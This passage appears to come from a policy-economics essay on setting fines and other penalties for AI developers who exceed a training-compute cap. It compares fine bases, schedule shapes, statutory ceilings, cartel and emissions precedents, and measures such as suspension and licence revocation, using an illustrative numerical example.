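If the authority cuts the fine for a 10x run to $1.5 billion, a developer whose rival is at 43x would earn $235 million at 10x, more than by staying at 43x. Once both are at 10x, neither gains by going back up. If the rival complies, a 10x run still loses $20 million, so full compliance remains stable. The lower fine therefore makes the worst outcome less dangerous without encouraging new breaches. If the authority cut the fine to $1 billion, however, a developer with a compliant rival would earn $290 million at 10x, and compliance would break down.

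In this example, the fine for a 10x run must be between about $1.47 billion and $1.55 billion to have the good effect without the bad one. No authority could set fines that precisely for real developers. But the general point matters for a compute cap, because competing developers may well breach it together. If one company believes its rivals have exceeded the cap, it has more reason to exceed it too, and it may expect inspectors to be too busy to investigate everyone.

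Bond and Hagerty note that the problem goes away if the authority has enough resources to penalise everyone. That is unrealistic for a police force, but a compute cap might constrain only a handful of developers. The authority could keep enough inspectors to investigate all of them at once, and tell the developers that it has.

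## Choosing what the fine is based on and how steeply it rises

To turn a measured overrun into a fine, the drafter has to choose a base, the quantity that determines the fine, and a shape, how quickly the fine rises as the base grows. A company will try to reduce whatever raises its fine, so the best base for a compute cap is FLOP over the cap, because a developer can lower that fine only by using less computation or hiding it. The shape is harder to choose. A constant rate per FLOP keeps overruns small even if the authority misjudges what computation is worth, but the fines for large runs soon become enormous.

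### Five possible bases

| Base | Does the fine rise with the overrun? | How easily can the authority prove it? | Large and small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company turnover | No | Easily, from audited accounts | Much heavier for large or diversified firms |
| Computing cost | Yes | Fairly easily for rented chips, less so for chips the developer owns | Lighter for firms that get computation cheaply |
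| FLOP over the cap | Yes | With site records; errors matter most near the cap | Same fine for the same overrun |
| Estimated gain | Yes, up to the developer's most profitable size | With difficulty, because the best evidence is the developer's own forecasts | Heavier for firms that can earn more from the model |
| Estimated harm | Yes, if larger runs are more dangerous | Hardly at all before an accident | Same fine for equally dangerous runs |

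A fine set at a fixed percentage of turnover rises with the size of the firm but not with the size of the breach. At 1%, a developer with a turnover of $10 billion would owe $100 million for any overrun, and a conglomerate with $400 billion would owe $4 billion. Bageri, Katsoulacos and Spagnolo (2013), in *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue*, see no good reason why a firm active in many markets should pay more than a specialist for the same offence. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, an offender's wealth matters only as a limit on the fine. By that reasoning, turnover may help to set a ceiling but doesn't measure how serious a breach is.

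A legislature that insists on basing the fine on turnover could make the percentage rise with the size of the overrun. A rate of 2.1% for each additional multiple of the cap would come to $840 million per multiple for a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, but only $2.1 million for a new company with a turnover of $100 million. The law would therefore also need a minimum fine in dollars per FLOP.

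A fine based on computing cost, as in California's vetoed SB 1047, rises with the overrun. However, a company that designs its own chips or buys them in bulk may pay less per FLOP than a start-up that rents them, and would then owe less for the same overrun. The authority could avoid this by applying a standard price to all computation, but that would be equivalent to setting the fine per FLOP.

A fine based on the developer's gain does not limit the size of the run. Suppose the authority fines the developer in the running example an amount equal to its gain net of computing cost. At a 50% chance of detection, the developer expects to keep half of that gain, which is $146 million at 2x, $455 million at 10x and $607 million at 43x. Its best run is still 43x, because the amount it expects to keep rises with the overrun even though the fine does too. A fine of more than twice the gain would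 make every overrun lose money, but below that level the fine provides no marginal deterrence.

Economists often favour basing the fine on harm. Polinsky and Shavell show that if the authority catches every offender, a fine equal to the harm leads people to offend only when they gain more than others lose. The authority can set this fine without knowing anyone's gain. The fine can also be based on expected harm, which is the relevant kind for a training run that has not yet hurt anyone.

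Expected harm is hard to estimate. Suppose a 10x run adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so at a 50% chance of detection the fine should be $20 billion. If the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand, the fine should be $2 billion. A court has no reliable way to choose between those figures. The legislature could instead make a rough judgement about danger once, when it sets a rate per FLOP. The authority would then have to prove only the amount of computation in each case.

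### How the base of a fine affects cartel prices

Cartel fines are a useful comparison because economists have studied how the base of a fine changes what offenders do. A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high. Once it has decided to break the law, it still has to choose a price, much as a developer that has decided to exceed a cap still has to choose the size of its training run.

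Competition authorities usually base fines on sales. The European Commission typically takes 15–20% of a firm's annual sales of the product and multiplies it by the number of years the cartel lasted (Haucap, Karacuka and Inke, 2025, *An empirical inquiry into cartel overcharges and cartel fines*). It adds an "entry fee" of 15–25% of one year's sales to discourage short cartels. The American guidelines start from 20% of the affected sales, on the assumption that price-fixing typically yields a gain of 10%.

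Bageri and colleagues show how a fine on sales can make a cartel raise its price. Let Q be the quantity the cartel sells, R(Q) its revenue and c the cost of making each unit. The authority fines the cartel with probability β and takes a share φ of its revenue. The cartel's expected profit is

R(Q) − cQ − βφR(Q)

and the cartel earns most where

R′(Q) = c / (1 − βφ)

Without a fine, the right-hand side would be c. The fine makes the cartel behave as if its costs were higher, so it sells less and charges more. A small increase above the monopoly price barely reduces the cartel's profit before the fine is deducted, but it lowers revenue and therefore the fine.

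Katsoulacos, Motchenkova and Ulph (2015), in *Penalizing Cartels*, compare this with other bases. A fine on profit leaves the price unchanged because the cartel keeps a smaller share of the same profit. In their model, a profit-based fine has the same effect on prices and on the number of cartels as a flat fine. They recommend basing the fine on the overcharge, which is the cartel's price minus the competitive price. To get a sum of money, they multiply the overcharge by the quantity that firms would sell under competition. The cartel cannot change that quantity, so it can lower its fine only by lowering its price.

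The table applies the three bases to a simple market from Bageri and colleagues, where each unit costs 30 to make and the quantity sold is 100 minus the price. The chance of a fine is 40%. The rates for profit and overcharge are assumptions, chosen to make the fines similar in size.

| Base of the fine | Rate | Cartel's price | Fine if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine | – | 65.0 | 0 |
| Revenue | 30% | 67.0 | 663 |
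| Profit | 54% | 65.0 | 662 |
| Overcharge | 30% | 60.8 | 647 |

The fines are almost equal, but the cartel's price is about 6 higher when the fine is based on revenue than when it is based on the overcharge. Bageri and colleagues calculate that the revenue-based fine in this market leaves consumers about 11% worse off than the same cartel would without a fine, measured by consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay). The comparison covers only cartels that form despite the fine. A higher fine on revenue also prevents some cartels, and Bageri and colleagues accept that the overall effect could go either way.

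FLOP over the cap corresponds to a cartel's overcharge, because it measures what the law is trying to reduce. The developer's gain corresponds to the cartel's profit, and sales of the illegal model correspond to its revenue. A developer could reduce a fine based on sales by delaying the release or using the model only inside the company, without making the training run any smaller.

The theory assumes that managers think carefully about how their price affects a possible fine, and Bageri and colleagues acknowledge that many may not. *How the design of cartel fines affects prices* (Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren, 2025) tested this with 279 students, mainly undergraduates, in an Amsterdam laboratory. Groups of three competed on price and could vote to form a cartel, which let them discuss prices in a chat window. In each round, a cartel had a 20% chance of detection. The experiment set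 the fine rates so that expected fines were equal whichever base applied.

The average price in markets with a cartel was 71.50 under revenue-based fines, 67.41 under profit-based fines and 64.60 under overcharge-based fines. Prices that cartels agreed on, explicitly or implicitly, followed the same order, and under revenue-based fines they averaged slightly above the monopoly price of 73.50. The base did not significantly affect how often participants formed cartels. The participants were students with an on-screen calculator, and the stakes were small, with average earnings of about €16, but they noticed what determined the fine and adjusted their prices. A company with lawyers and a budget for each training run should find this easier.

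Another experiment gives less support to graduated penalties. Crede and Lu (2019), in *Endogenous fines and detection probabilities for cartel deterrence*, let groups of three students agree on a high price or a low one. In the baseline, every cartel faced a fine of 12 points and a 20% chance of detection. In a second version, the fine fell to 2 points for the low price and stayed at 12 for the high one. This had no significant effect on the number of high-price cartels. When the chance of detection rose with the price instead, fewer cartels chose the high price. But average market prices did not fall in any version, and cartels at the low price were more stable.

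Crede and Lu wanted to study trust between cartel members, so they set the graduated penalties to give both prices the same expected profit. Their experiment therefore does not test whether offenders choose a smaller breach when it is more profitable. It does suggest being careful about creating steps by lowering the penalty for small breaches, which can make a small breach a safe choice. A drafter with room under the penalty ceiling should raise the penalty for large breaches instead.

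Haucap and colleagues describe a 2008 study of actual cartels by Yuliya Bolotova and John Connor, which found that fines rose with affected sales but fell as overcharges rose. Bolotova and Connor suggest that guilty pleas and leniency for firms that cooperate may explain this. If so, larger overcharges drew smaller fines because of reductions made after the authority applied its formula. Under a compute cap, discounts for cooperation could likewise leave developers with the largest overruns paying smaller fines than others, if those developers had the most to offer investigators.

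Haucap and colleagues find that cartel overcharges in the EU seem to have fallen after the Commission introduced its current method of setting fines in 2006, even though that method is based on sales. A poorly chosen base can still deter some offenders if the fines are heavy enough. Overcharges are also hard to measure, because researchers have to estimate what the price would have been without the cartel, which helps explain why authorities still use sales. An authority enforcing a compute cap does not have to trade a well-chosen base for one that is easier to measure, because the quantity it wants to limit appears in the site's own records.

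### Penalties for excess emissions and catches

Governments already charge by the unit for exceeding some limits. The EU's carbon market limits total greenhouse gas emissions from sites such as power stations and factories. The amended *Directive 2003/87/EC* (EUR-Lex, 2024) requires each operator to surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. An operator that falls short owes €100 for each tonne not covered, adjusted for inflation since 2013. It must still surrender the missing allowances, and the national government publishes its name.

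The duty to surrender the missing allowances matters as much as the fine. If operators only had to pay the fine, they would prefer it whenever an allowance cost more than the penalty rate, and the price of an allowance briefly passed €100 in early 2023. Because they must do both, a shortfall always costs them more than complying. A developer cannot give back computation it has already used, so the closest equivalent would be to make it delete the model as well as pay the fine, so that it loses what it gained.

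The US Acid Rain Program limits sulphur dioxide from power plants. Under the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, a plant that emits more than its allowances cover owes $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and must make up the excess out of later allowances. In 1995, the programme's first year, an allowance for one ton cost around $130, so the penalty was more than ten times the cost of complying.

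In the American programme's first year, every power plant complied, and operators responsible for more than 99% of emissions in the EU market typically comply each year. These records show that an authority can apply a constant rate per unit on a large scale without judging the gravity of each breach. They are weaker evidence that such a rate would deter AI developers. American power plants have monitors that record emissions continuously, so an excess is likely to be detected. A plant that needs to emit more can also buy allowances lawfully, whereas a developer that wanted a larger training run would have no legal way to get one unless the compute cap allowed trading.

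The EU's fishing rules penalize larger breaches at a higher rate. If a country's fleet exceeds its quota, the Commission reduces a later quota. Under the 2009 control regulation, it calculates the reduction by multiplying the excess catch by a factor that rises with the excess as a share of the quota.

| Excess catch as a share of the quota | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | 1.0 |
| Over 5%, up to 10% | 1.1 |
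| Over 10%, up to 20% | 1.2 |
| Over 20%, up to 40% | 1.4 |
| Over 40%, up to 50% | 1.8 |
| Over 50% | 2.0 |

If the excess is 100 tonnes or less, the multiplier is always 1.0, which protects small quotas from a heavy deduction over a few tonnes. Repeated overfishing brings a further multiplier of 1.5. The Commission still publishes deductions for overfishing, so the multipliers have not ended it, although nobody knows how much fleets would have caught without them. A compute cap could also charge more per unit as the breach grows. Keeping the multiplier at 1.0 for small overruns would be harder to justify unless they did little harm.

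### Five schedules for the running example

Extra computation is worth most to the developer just above the cap. There, with a 50% chance of detection, the fine has to rise by about $849 million for each additional multiple of the cap to cancel the gain. A constant rate of $849 million per 10^25 FLOP above the cap therefore removes the profit from every overrun. The fine is about $85 million for a run at 1.1 times the cap, $849 million at 2 times and $7.6 billion at 10 times.

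The table compares this rate with four other schedules. The three bands have fines of $600 million for runs up to 2x the cap, $1.9 billion for runs up to 10x and $2.5 billion for larger ones. The climbing rate is $100 million times the square of the excess, so a 3x run, which is two multiples over the cap, incurs a $400 million fine. The last column shows what the developer would do if each tenfold increase in computation were worth $2 billion to it instead of the assumed $1 billion.

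| Schedule | Fine at 1.1x | Fine at 2x | Fine at 10x | Fine at 100x | Best run | Best run if computation is worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fine of $2.5bn | $2.5bn | $2.5bn | $2.5bn | $2.5bn | Complies | 87x |
| Three bands | $600m | $600m | $1.9bn | $2.5bn | Complies | 87x |
| $849m per 10^25 FLOP over the cap | $85m | $849m | $7.6bn | $84bn | Complies | 2x |
| $2bn per tenfold increase | $83m | $602m | $2bn | $4bn | Complies | 43x |
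| Climbing rate | $1m | $100m | $8.1bn | $980bn | 2.6x | 3.4x |

Four of the schedules make the developer comply if the authority's assumptions are right, but their results differ greatly if the authority has underestimated the value of computation, the figure it knows least about. A developer that values computation twice as much as expected goes to only 2x under the constant rate, where it makes about $168 million, but goes to 87x under the flat fine or the bands.

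The rate per tenfold increase is a logarithmic schedule, and the value of computation in the example is also logarithmic. As the run grows, the fine for each additional FLOP therefore falls at the same pace as the value of that FLOP. This is a weakness, because a fine too low to deter the developer from a small overrun cannot do much to stop a large one. Under the constant rate, each additional FLOP adds the same amount to the fine, while its value to the developer keeps falling.

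The same difference appears if the authority overestimates its chance of detecting a breach. If the chance is 25% instead of the assumed 50%, the developer's best run is about 2x under the constant rate and about 22x under the logarithmic schedule.

The logarithmic schedule can also penalise several small breaches more heavily than one large breach. The fine for one 10x run is $2 billion, while the fines for two separate 5.5x models, which have the same total excess, come to almost $3 billion. The single large run is probably more dangerous. Under the constant rate, the total is $7.6 billion either way. Under a climbing rate, the total is highest when a developer puts all the excess into one model. This reflects the danger better, but it makes the rule for adding related runs together more important, because developers would try to present one large project as several smaller ones.

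The climbing rate has the smallest fines near the cap, but it makes small breaches profitable. The developer in the example trains at 2.6x and expects to make about $271 million. A drafter could prevent this by starting the rate at $849 million per multiple and raising it from there, but the constant rate already limits large overruns without the extra complexity.

The main drawback of the constant rate is the size of its fines for large runs. At 10x, a fine of $1.82 billion would be enough to cancel the developer's gain and deter the breach, but the constant rate sets a fine more than four times as high. At 43x, the fine is about $36 billion, which is likely to exceed what the law allows or what most developers could pay. If it does, the fine stops rising once it reaches that limit.

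### Just below a step

Bands are easy to explain and close to what Beccaria recommended, but the fine is flat within each band. A developer that has decided to pay a band's fine therefore has an incentive to use compute up to the top of that band, as long as the extra computation is worth its cost.

If the authority lowered the fine for the first band from $600 million to $300 million and left the others unchanged, the developer would lose $110 million on a 1.1x run but make $141 million on a 2x run. It would therefore train at 2x, the top of the band, and go no further because the fine jumps to $1.9 billion above that.

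This also makes measurement errors near a step very expensive. If inspectors record a 2x run as 2.05x, the fine rises by $1.6 billion, compared with about $42 million under the constant rate. A developer just above the step would have a strong incentive to falsify its records or challenge the measurement in court. A cautious developer would leave a margin below the step, so the effective limit of each band would depend partly on how accurately the authority measures.

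The fishing multipliers have a milder version of this problem. If a country with a quota of 10,000 tonnes catches 1,000 tonnes too much, it loses 1,100 tonnes of later quota. If it catches one more tonne, a higher multiplier applies to the whole excess and it loses 1,201 tonnes. Income tax systems usually avoid such jumps by applying the higher rate only to income above each threshold. A compute cap could do the same by charging a higher rate per FLOP only for the part of the overrun above a threshold, so that the total fine would rise continuously.

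However, penalties should sometimes jump as harm increases instead of rising smoothly, as *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) argues. In its model, heavier penalties deter more crime but make mistaken convictions more harmful, and courts can spend money on care to avoid mistakes. Society chooses the penalty and level of care that minimise the combined total of harm from crime, harm from mistaken convictions and spending on care.

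Rasmusen's numerical example has two groups of offenders. A light penalty deters the casual ones, a moderate penalty deters hardly anyone else, and only a heavy penalty deters the serious ones. When the harm from each crime rises from 15 to 16, the best penalty jumps from 3.20 to 21.91, because the gain from deterring serious offenders now outweighs the damage done by heavily punishing innocent people by mistake. A penalty in between would make those mistakes more harmful than a light penalty would, without deterring many more offenders.

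Developers subject to a compute cap could fall into two such groups. Some might exceed it through carelessness and respond to a modest fine, while others might be in a race and respond only to a very large one. With so few developers, the number of breaches would probably drop suddenly at certain points as the fine rose. A larger measured overrun is also less likely to be a mistake. Measurement error may make an honest developer appear to be at 1.1x the cap, but hardly at 10x. That gives the authority another reason to keep fines low near the cap and increase them sharply once error cannot explain the overrun.

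Rasmusen's argument concerns separate crimes and does not cover offenders who choose between a smaller crime and a larger one. Rasmusen thinks jumps in the penalty would very likely remain if the model included that choice, because marginal deterrence calls for steeper penalties. But a developer can choose its run size almost exactly, so some developers will stop just below any jump. A drafter should therefore put a jump only where a run just below it would be tolerable. The best place is just below the size needed to win a large contract over a rival's model.

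### Keeping the rate in line with the cap

When the authority lowers the cap to keep up with better algorithms, a constant rate in dollars per FLOP can become too low. Suppose the cap in the example falls by half, to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, while the fine stays at $849 million per 10^25 FLOP. The first FLOP beyond the new cap is worth about twice as much to the developer as the first beyond the old one. The developer's best run is now 10^25 FLOP, the same as the old cap, and it gains about $84 million by ignoring the change. To deter every overrun again, the authority would have to raise the rate to about $1.72 billion per 10^25 FLOP.

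The drafter can avoid most of this problem by setting the rate per multiple of the cap instead of per FLOP. If the rate is $849 million per multiple, halving the cap doubles the fine for each excess FLOP, and the developer's best run is then about 1.01 times the new cap. The authority would still need to review the rate as computing costs and the value of AI models changed, but it would not have to amend the penalty every time it lowered the cap.

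## Fitting the schedule under a maximum penalty

Under the constant rate, the fine for a 43x run is $36 billion, far above any realistic maximum, whether the law, the company's assets or the courts set it. The drafter may therefore have to lower the penalties for small overruns to keep them below those for large ones.

### Where ceilings come from

The most visible ceiling is the statutory maximum. For the running example, assume the developer has annual turnover of $50 billion and the law copies the EU AI Act's limit of 3% of turnover. The highest possible fine is then $1.5 billion.

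A company's assets can limit the fine it pays to less than the statutory maximum. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, if the harm is greater than the offender's wealth, the best available fine takes all of that wealth, and it still deters too few people. Limited liability has the same effect on companies, because shareholders can lose only what they invested. If a start-up has $800 million in assets, raising its fine from $1 billion to $10 billion makes no difference to its owners.

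A large company could exploit this by giving an illegal run to a subsidiary that owns very little. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same problem with employees and contractors. If only the agent is fined and it cannot pay in full, the agent and its principal jointly escape part of the penalty, so they recommend fining the principal. A compute cap should therefore make the parent company liable, along with anyone who commissioned the run.

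Courts may also strike down a fine that is too large for the offence. In the United States, they do so under the Excessive Fines Clause of the Eighth Amendment. In the leading case, *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it, although federal law required travellers to report sums above $10,000. The Supreme Court held that taking all the money would be "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence.

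The Heritage Foundation's *Excessive Fines* explains that the clause also covers civil penalties that serve partly to punish, which would probably include a fine for breaching a compute cap. According to the essay, courts apply the test with deference to the legislature's power to set punishments, so legislatures have wide latitude in setting fines.

It is less certain that companies can rely on the clause. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *BFI, Inc. v. Kelco Disposal, Inc*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in a separate opinion that they can, because paying a penalty, unlike remaining silent, is something a corporation can do as an entity. The majority left the question open. Business groups care about the answer. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers are supporting a pilot whose $95,000 plane Alaska wants to take over a six-pack of beer, according to Law360's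 *Chamber Tells Justices Plane Forfeiture Should Be Blocked*.

In *Jouppi v. State* (2025), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the pilot. It treated the forfeiture as a fine but did not find it grossly disproportional to the harm. The US Supreme Court heard his appeal on 1 December 2026. Somin (2026), in *Thoughts on Today's Supreme Court Excessive Fines Clause Oral Argument*, urges the justices to reject the "instrumentality" argument, which would give governments more freedom to take property used to commit a crime. The outcome could matter for a compute cap, because chips are the instrument of an illegal training run and may be worth more than the highest fine.

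In the European Union, the AI Act requires penalties to be proportionate, and Article 49(3) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids penalties that are disproportionate to the criminal offence.

These rules restrict penalties for small overruns more than penalties for large ones. A developer could easily argue that $1.5 billion is excessive for a run at 1.05 times the cap, especially if the overrun was accidental, but less easily for a run at 43 times the cap. A court may also see a run as less serious if it has not yet harmed anyone, so the legislature should explain in the law why larger overruns are more dangerous.

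### The maximum for every breach

One influential argument implies that every breach should receive the maximum penalty. In *Crime and Punishment*, Gary Becker (1968) looked for the combination of detection and punishment that minimises the total cost to society, counting the harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of the punishments themselves. A fine costs society almost nothing apart from collection, because it moves money from one party to another.

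If offenders respond only to the expected penalty, the authority can halve the chance of detection, double the fine, and deter as many offences while spending less on inspectors. It can repeat this until the fine reaches the ceiling. In the running example, an expected penalty of $1,213 million requires a fine of $2.43 billion at 50% detection, $12.1 billion at 10% and $121 billion at 1%.

Becker saw limits to raising penalties. Juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, so a higher penalty can make convictions more expensive. If offenders enjoy risk, a small chance of a huge penalty deters them less than a good chance of a moderate one. Becker also expected that more harmful crimes would justify both more detection and heavier punishment. His figures for American state prisons in 1960 fit that pattern, with murderers serving about ten years before their first release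 and burglars about two.

Stigler replied that if minor offences already carry the maximum penalty, nothing can be added for worse ones. To avoid this, he said, the expected penalty must rise at least as fast as the offender's expected gain at every size of offence. Under a ceiling, no schedule can keep doing that for a developer whose gain keeps growing with the size of the breach.

Steven Shavell worked out what this means for the smaller offence in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992). In his model, each person can choose between harmful acts, and enforcement is general, so the authority is equally likely to detect any of the acts. Penalties may then need to rise more steeply with harm than if each person could commit only one kind of act. If enforcement is specific to each act, the best penalties are equal, as in Shavell's 1991 analysis. Wilde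 (1992), in *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence*, likewise finds that the argument for grading penalties across crimes depends on enforcement costs being joint, meaning the same spending helps catch offenders of both kinds.

Polinsky and Shavell explain the result with an example in which two acts are equally likely to be detected and all offenders have the same wealth. The fine for the worse act should equal an offender's entire wealth. Even then, some people remain under-deterred, because the enforcement needed for full deterrence would cost too much. The expected fine for the lesser act should equal its harm if people can't switch between the acts, but should be lower if they can.

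Suppose a 2x run causes $200 million in expected harm and the authority detects half of all breaches. A fine of $400 million makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. If the authority cuts the fine to $380 million, the expected penalty falls to $190 million. The developers newly tempted into a 2x run gain between $190 million and $200 million from it, so society loses at most $10 million on each. But a developer that switches to a 2x run from a much larger one may spare society billions.

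This calculation counts the developer's gain as a gain to society, and Stigler thought that was seldom justified for crimes. A drafter who gives no weight to the profits of an illegal model must count the full $200 million of harm from each new 2x run. The cut is then worth making only if enough developers move down from larger runs. Polinsky and Shavell accept that leaving out offenders' gains would call for stronger deterrence, possibly of every offence.

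Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, extend the analysis to activities that people can carry out at many levels, such as training computation. In their model, the authority monitors every level at the same rate but can vary how often it prosecutes and how heavily it punishes. They find that some range of very minor acts should be legal, and that the expected penalty for less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm. For more harmful acts, it may rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment.

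Bond and Hagerty point out that the leniency in Mookherjee and Png's best schedule lets some people commit acts that harm others, even though the authority could easily have deterred them. The authority allows these acts because a heavier penalty for them would push other people towards worse ones.

### A ceiling of $1.5 billion

In the running example, the penalty rises by a constant $849 million per multiple of the cap and reaches the assumed $1.5 billion ceiling at about 2.8x. Until then, each additional multiple adds about $424 million to the expected penalty. Just above 2.8x, another multiple adds no penalty but is still worth about $147 million to the developer after computing costs. The developer therefore trains at 43x, far above the range that the schedule covers. It gains $1,213 million, faces an expected penalty of $750 million and keeps about $463 million.

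Changing the shape of the schedule cannot make the 43x run unprofitable, because the expected penalty cannot exceed $750 million at this ceiling and level of detection. It can only make a smaller run more attractive, which requires letting the developer keep at least $463 million from that run. A run must be at least about 3.05x to earn that much, even if the authority doesn't fine it.

Suppose the authority leaves overruns up to 3.1x unpunished and charges $1.5 billion for anything larger. The developer earns $470 million at 3.1x, slightly more than it would at 43x after paying the fine, so it stops at 3.1x. The maximum fine is the same as before, but the run is a fourteenth of the size.

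The drawback is that other developers, which would have complied, now also exceed the cap. The table compares four schedules and four developers. One developer has chips for only a 2x run but otherwise matches the main example. The other three can train at any size and value each tenfold increase in computation at $500 million, $1 billion (the main example) and $2 billion respectively. The chance of detection is 50%, and all the figures are assumed or calculated from assumptions.

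| Schedule, with a $1.5bn maximum | Chips for 2x only | Tenfold worth $500m | Tenfold worth $1bn | Tenfold worth $2bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine up to 3.1x, then the maximum | 2x | 3.1x | 3.1x | 87x |
| $390m up to 5x, then the maximum | 2x | 5x | 5x | 87x |
| $585m up to 6.5x, then the maximum | Complies | 6.5x | 6.5x | 87x |
| $849m per multiple until it reaches the maximum | Complies | Complies | 43x | 87x |

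The last column shows the limits of leniency. A developer that values computation at twice the assumed amount still gains about $2.27 billion from an 87x run after the expected penalty. Deterring it would require extending the unpunished range to about 16x, and few people would consider a limit that loose to be a cap.

The two middle schedules show the tradeoff between general and marginal deterrence within the same $1.5 billion. A fine of $585 million for small breaches is just enough to deter the developer with few chips. But it also makes small breaches less attractive to the main developer, which would return to 43x unless the authority moved the step up from 3.1x to 6.5x. A drafter should prefer the lenient schedule if most developers could gain more than $750 million from a very large run, and the strict one if only a few could. The drafter has to partly guess which is true, because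 nobody outside the companies knows those gains.

Mookherjee and Png's finding also does not support an unpunished range this wide. They would legalise very minor acts, and a run at three times the cap is minor only if the cap is well below the point where models become dangerous. In practice, 3.1 times the cap becomes the legal limit. It would be more honest to raise the cap to that level and tell developers so, unless the legislature wants to keep the breach an offence for another reason, such as keeping the power to stop a run.

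Better detection removes the conflict. When the probability of detection is about 81%, the expected penalty at the ceiling reaches $1,213 million, and the main developer complies under either a flat maximum or the constant rate. The authority could then reduce the constant rate to about $524 million per multiple and still make every overrun lose money. The lower rate would make fines near the cap easier to defend in court and less damaging when inspectors make a measurement error.

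Even if inspectors caught every breach, a maximum penalty below $1,213 million would not deter the main developer. Under the 3% rule, the maximum is that low for any developer with turnover below about $40 billion, so it would not deter one with the same gain. The developer that values computation at twice the assumed amount gains about $3 billion from its best run, so even a $1.5 billion fine that was certain to be imposed would not deter it.

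### When the first breach could be catastrophic

Leniency towards small overruns makes sense only if they are relatively safe. If a run at 1.1 times the cap could produce a model that nobody can control, letting developers train at 3.1 times the cap without a fine would be reckless.

Whether the lenient schedule is safer depends on how danger grows with computation. Suppose two developers would comply if every breach carried the maximum penalty, while a third would train at 43x. Under the lenient schedule, all three would train at 3.1x. If the risks are small enough to add up, the lenient schedule is safer only if a 43x run is more than three times as dangerous as a 3.1x run. If danger were proportional to the computation beyond the cap, the 43x run would be about 20 times as dangerous, and the lenient schedule would be much safer. If danger grew with the logarithm of computation, the 43x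 run would be only about 3.3 times as dangerous, and the two schedules would be nearly equal. If every breach were equally dangerous, the lenient schedule would triple the risk.

A common answer is to set the cap low enough that small overruns are still safe, as MIRI does in its draft treaty. This works if the danger begins far enough above the cap. In the example, the cap is 10^25 FLOP and runs up to 3.1 times the cap go unpunished. If the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, the largest unpunished run is about a third of the dangerous size.

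However, a lower cap cannot make up for a low maximum penalty. Before penalties, the main developer earns exactly $750 million more at 43x than at 3.05x, and that difference depends on the two amounts of computation, not on the cap. With a $1.5 billion maximum and 50% detection, the authority cannot hold this developer below about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, even by cutting the cap to a tenth of its present level. If the danger begins at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the authority has to change something other than the cap. A low cap still leaves a margin for accidents and for developers that intend to comply, but it blocks more harmless runs.

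Raising the maximum fine costs less than hiring inspectors. With a 50% chance of detection, deterring the main developer takes a fine of $2.43 billion, which is a little under 5% of the assumed turnover, so a legislature could do it by raising the maximum from 3% to 5%. A very large fine for a small breach is also easier to justify as proportionate if even a small breach could be catastrophic. But a higher maximum adds no deterrence for a company that lacks the assets to pay, and a developer that values computation more than expected would still breach the cap.

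The remaining option is to stop the run physically, by cutting the power or the network connection or by taking control of the chips. This protects the public even from a developer that ignores fines, provided that inspectors arrive before the run passes the dangerous point. It also reduces the expected gain from a breach for a developer that does respond to money. Suppose a developer whose breach is detected gets nothing of value from the run but has still paid for all the extra computation. At 50% detection, the developer's best run falls to about 22x, and its expected gain before any fine falls from $1,213 million to $461 million. A fine of about $922 million, well below the ceiling, would then deter every overrun.

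The assumption that a stopped run is worthless is optimistic, because the developer may have saved copies of the partly trained model. If inspectors stop a 43x run halfway, those copies could leave the developer with a 22x model, so the authority would need to secure them as well as the chips. Inspectors can monitor the compute count at a declared site and act as soon as it passes the cap, but they may not learn of a run at an undeclared site until it is finished.

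If a legislature believes that even the smallest breach could be catastrophic, it should give up the lenient range. The money is then best spent on inspectors with the power to stop a run, and the maximum penalty should be high enough to deter developers that expect to evade them. A graduated penalty makes more sense where the cap is well below the point where models become dangerous and the authority mainly fears a run many times larger than the cap.

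### Penalties above the highest fine

Once a fine reaches its maximum, a regulator can still add other penalties. Becker notes that fines transfer money, while prison and most other punishments also burden the rest of society. When an AI company is suspended, its customers lose a service, and nobody receives what the company loses. This is a reason to use the fine first and reserve other penalties for breaches that the fine cannot deter.

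Suspending a developer's access to chips is the easiest of these penalties to grade, because the authority can vary its length. Suppose each month of suspension costs the developer in the example $100 million. The authority charges the constant rate up to the $1.5 billion ceiling, then adds a four-month suspension for runs between 6x and 10x and a ten-month suspension for larger runs. At 50% detection, the combined expected penalties for these two groups are $950 million and $1,250 million. Every overrun then loses money, and the authority does not need to treat small breaches leniently.

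A suspension can also hurt a company that has too few assets to pay a large fine. A start-up with $800 million cannot pay $1.5 billion, but it has a lot to lose from ten months without chips while its competitors continue. However, the effect of a suspension is harder to predict than that of a fine. A company with spare models to sell might hardly notice a short suspension, and one that can rent chips abroad might evade it. Where possible, the suspension should cover only training, so that hospitals and other customers do not lose services they depend on.

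If the law requires a licence for large training runs, the authority can revoke it. Permanent revocation adds only one step to the penalty schedule, because a developer that expects to lose its licence at 10x faces no further licence penalty at 100x. The authority can add more steps by restricting the licence instead of revoking it. For example, a 5x breach might limit the developer to runs below half the cap for a year, and a 20x breach might limit it to runs below a tenth of the cap for three years.

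Personal liability applies to the people who choose the size of a training run. Fines on individuals are weak because, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, a company and its employees can shift a financial penalty between them by contract. A company could promise to reimburse a research director's fine, but it cannot serve the director's prison sentence. Prison can be worthwhile even when the company can pay its own fine in full, because a company can punish its staff only financially, by cutting their pay or dismissing them.

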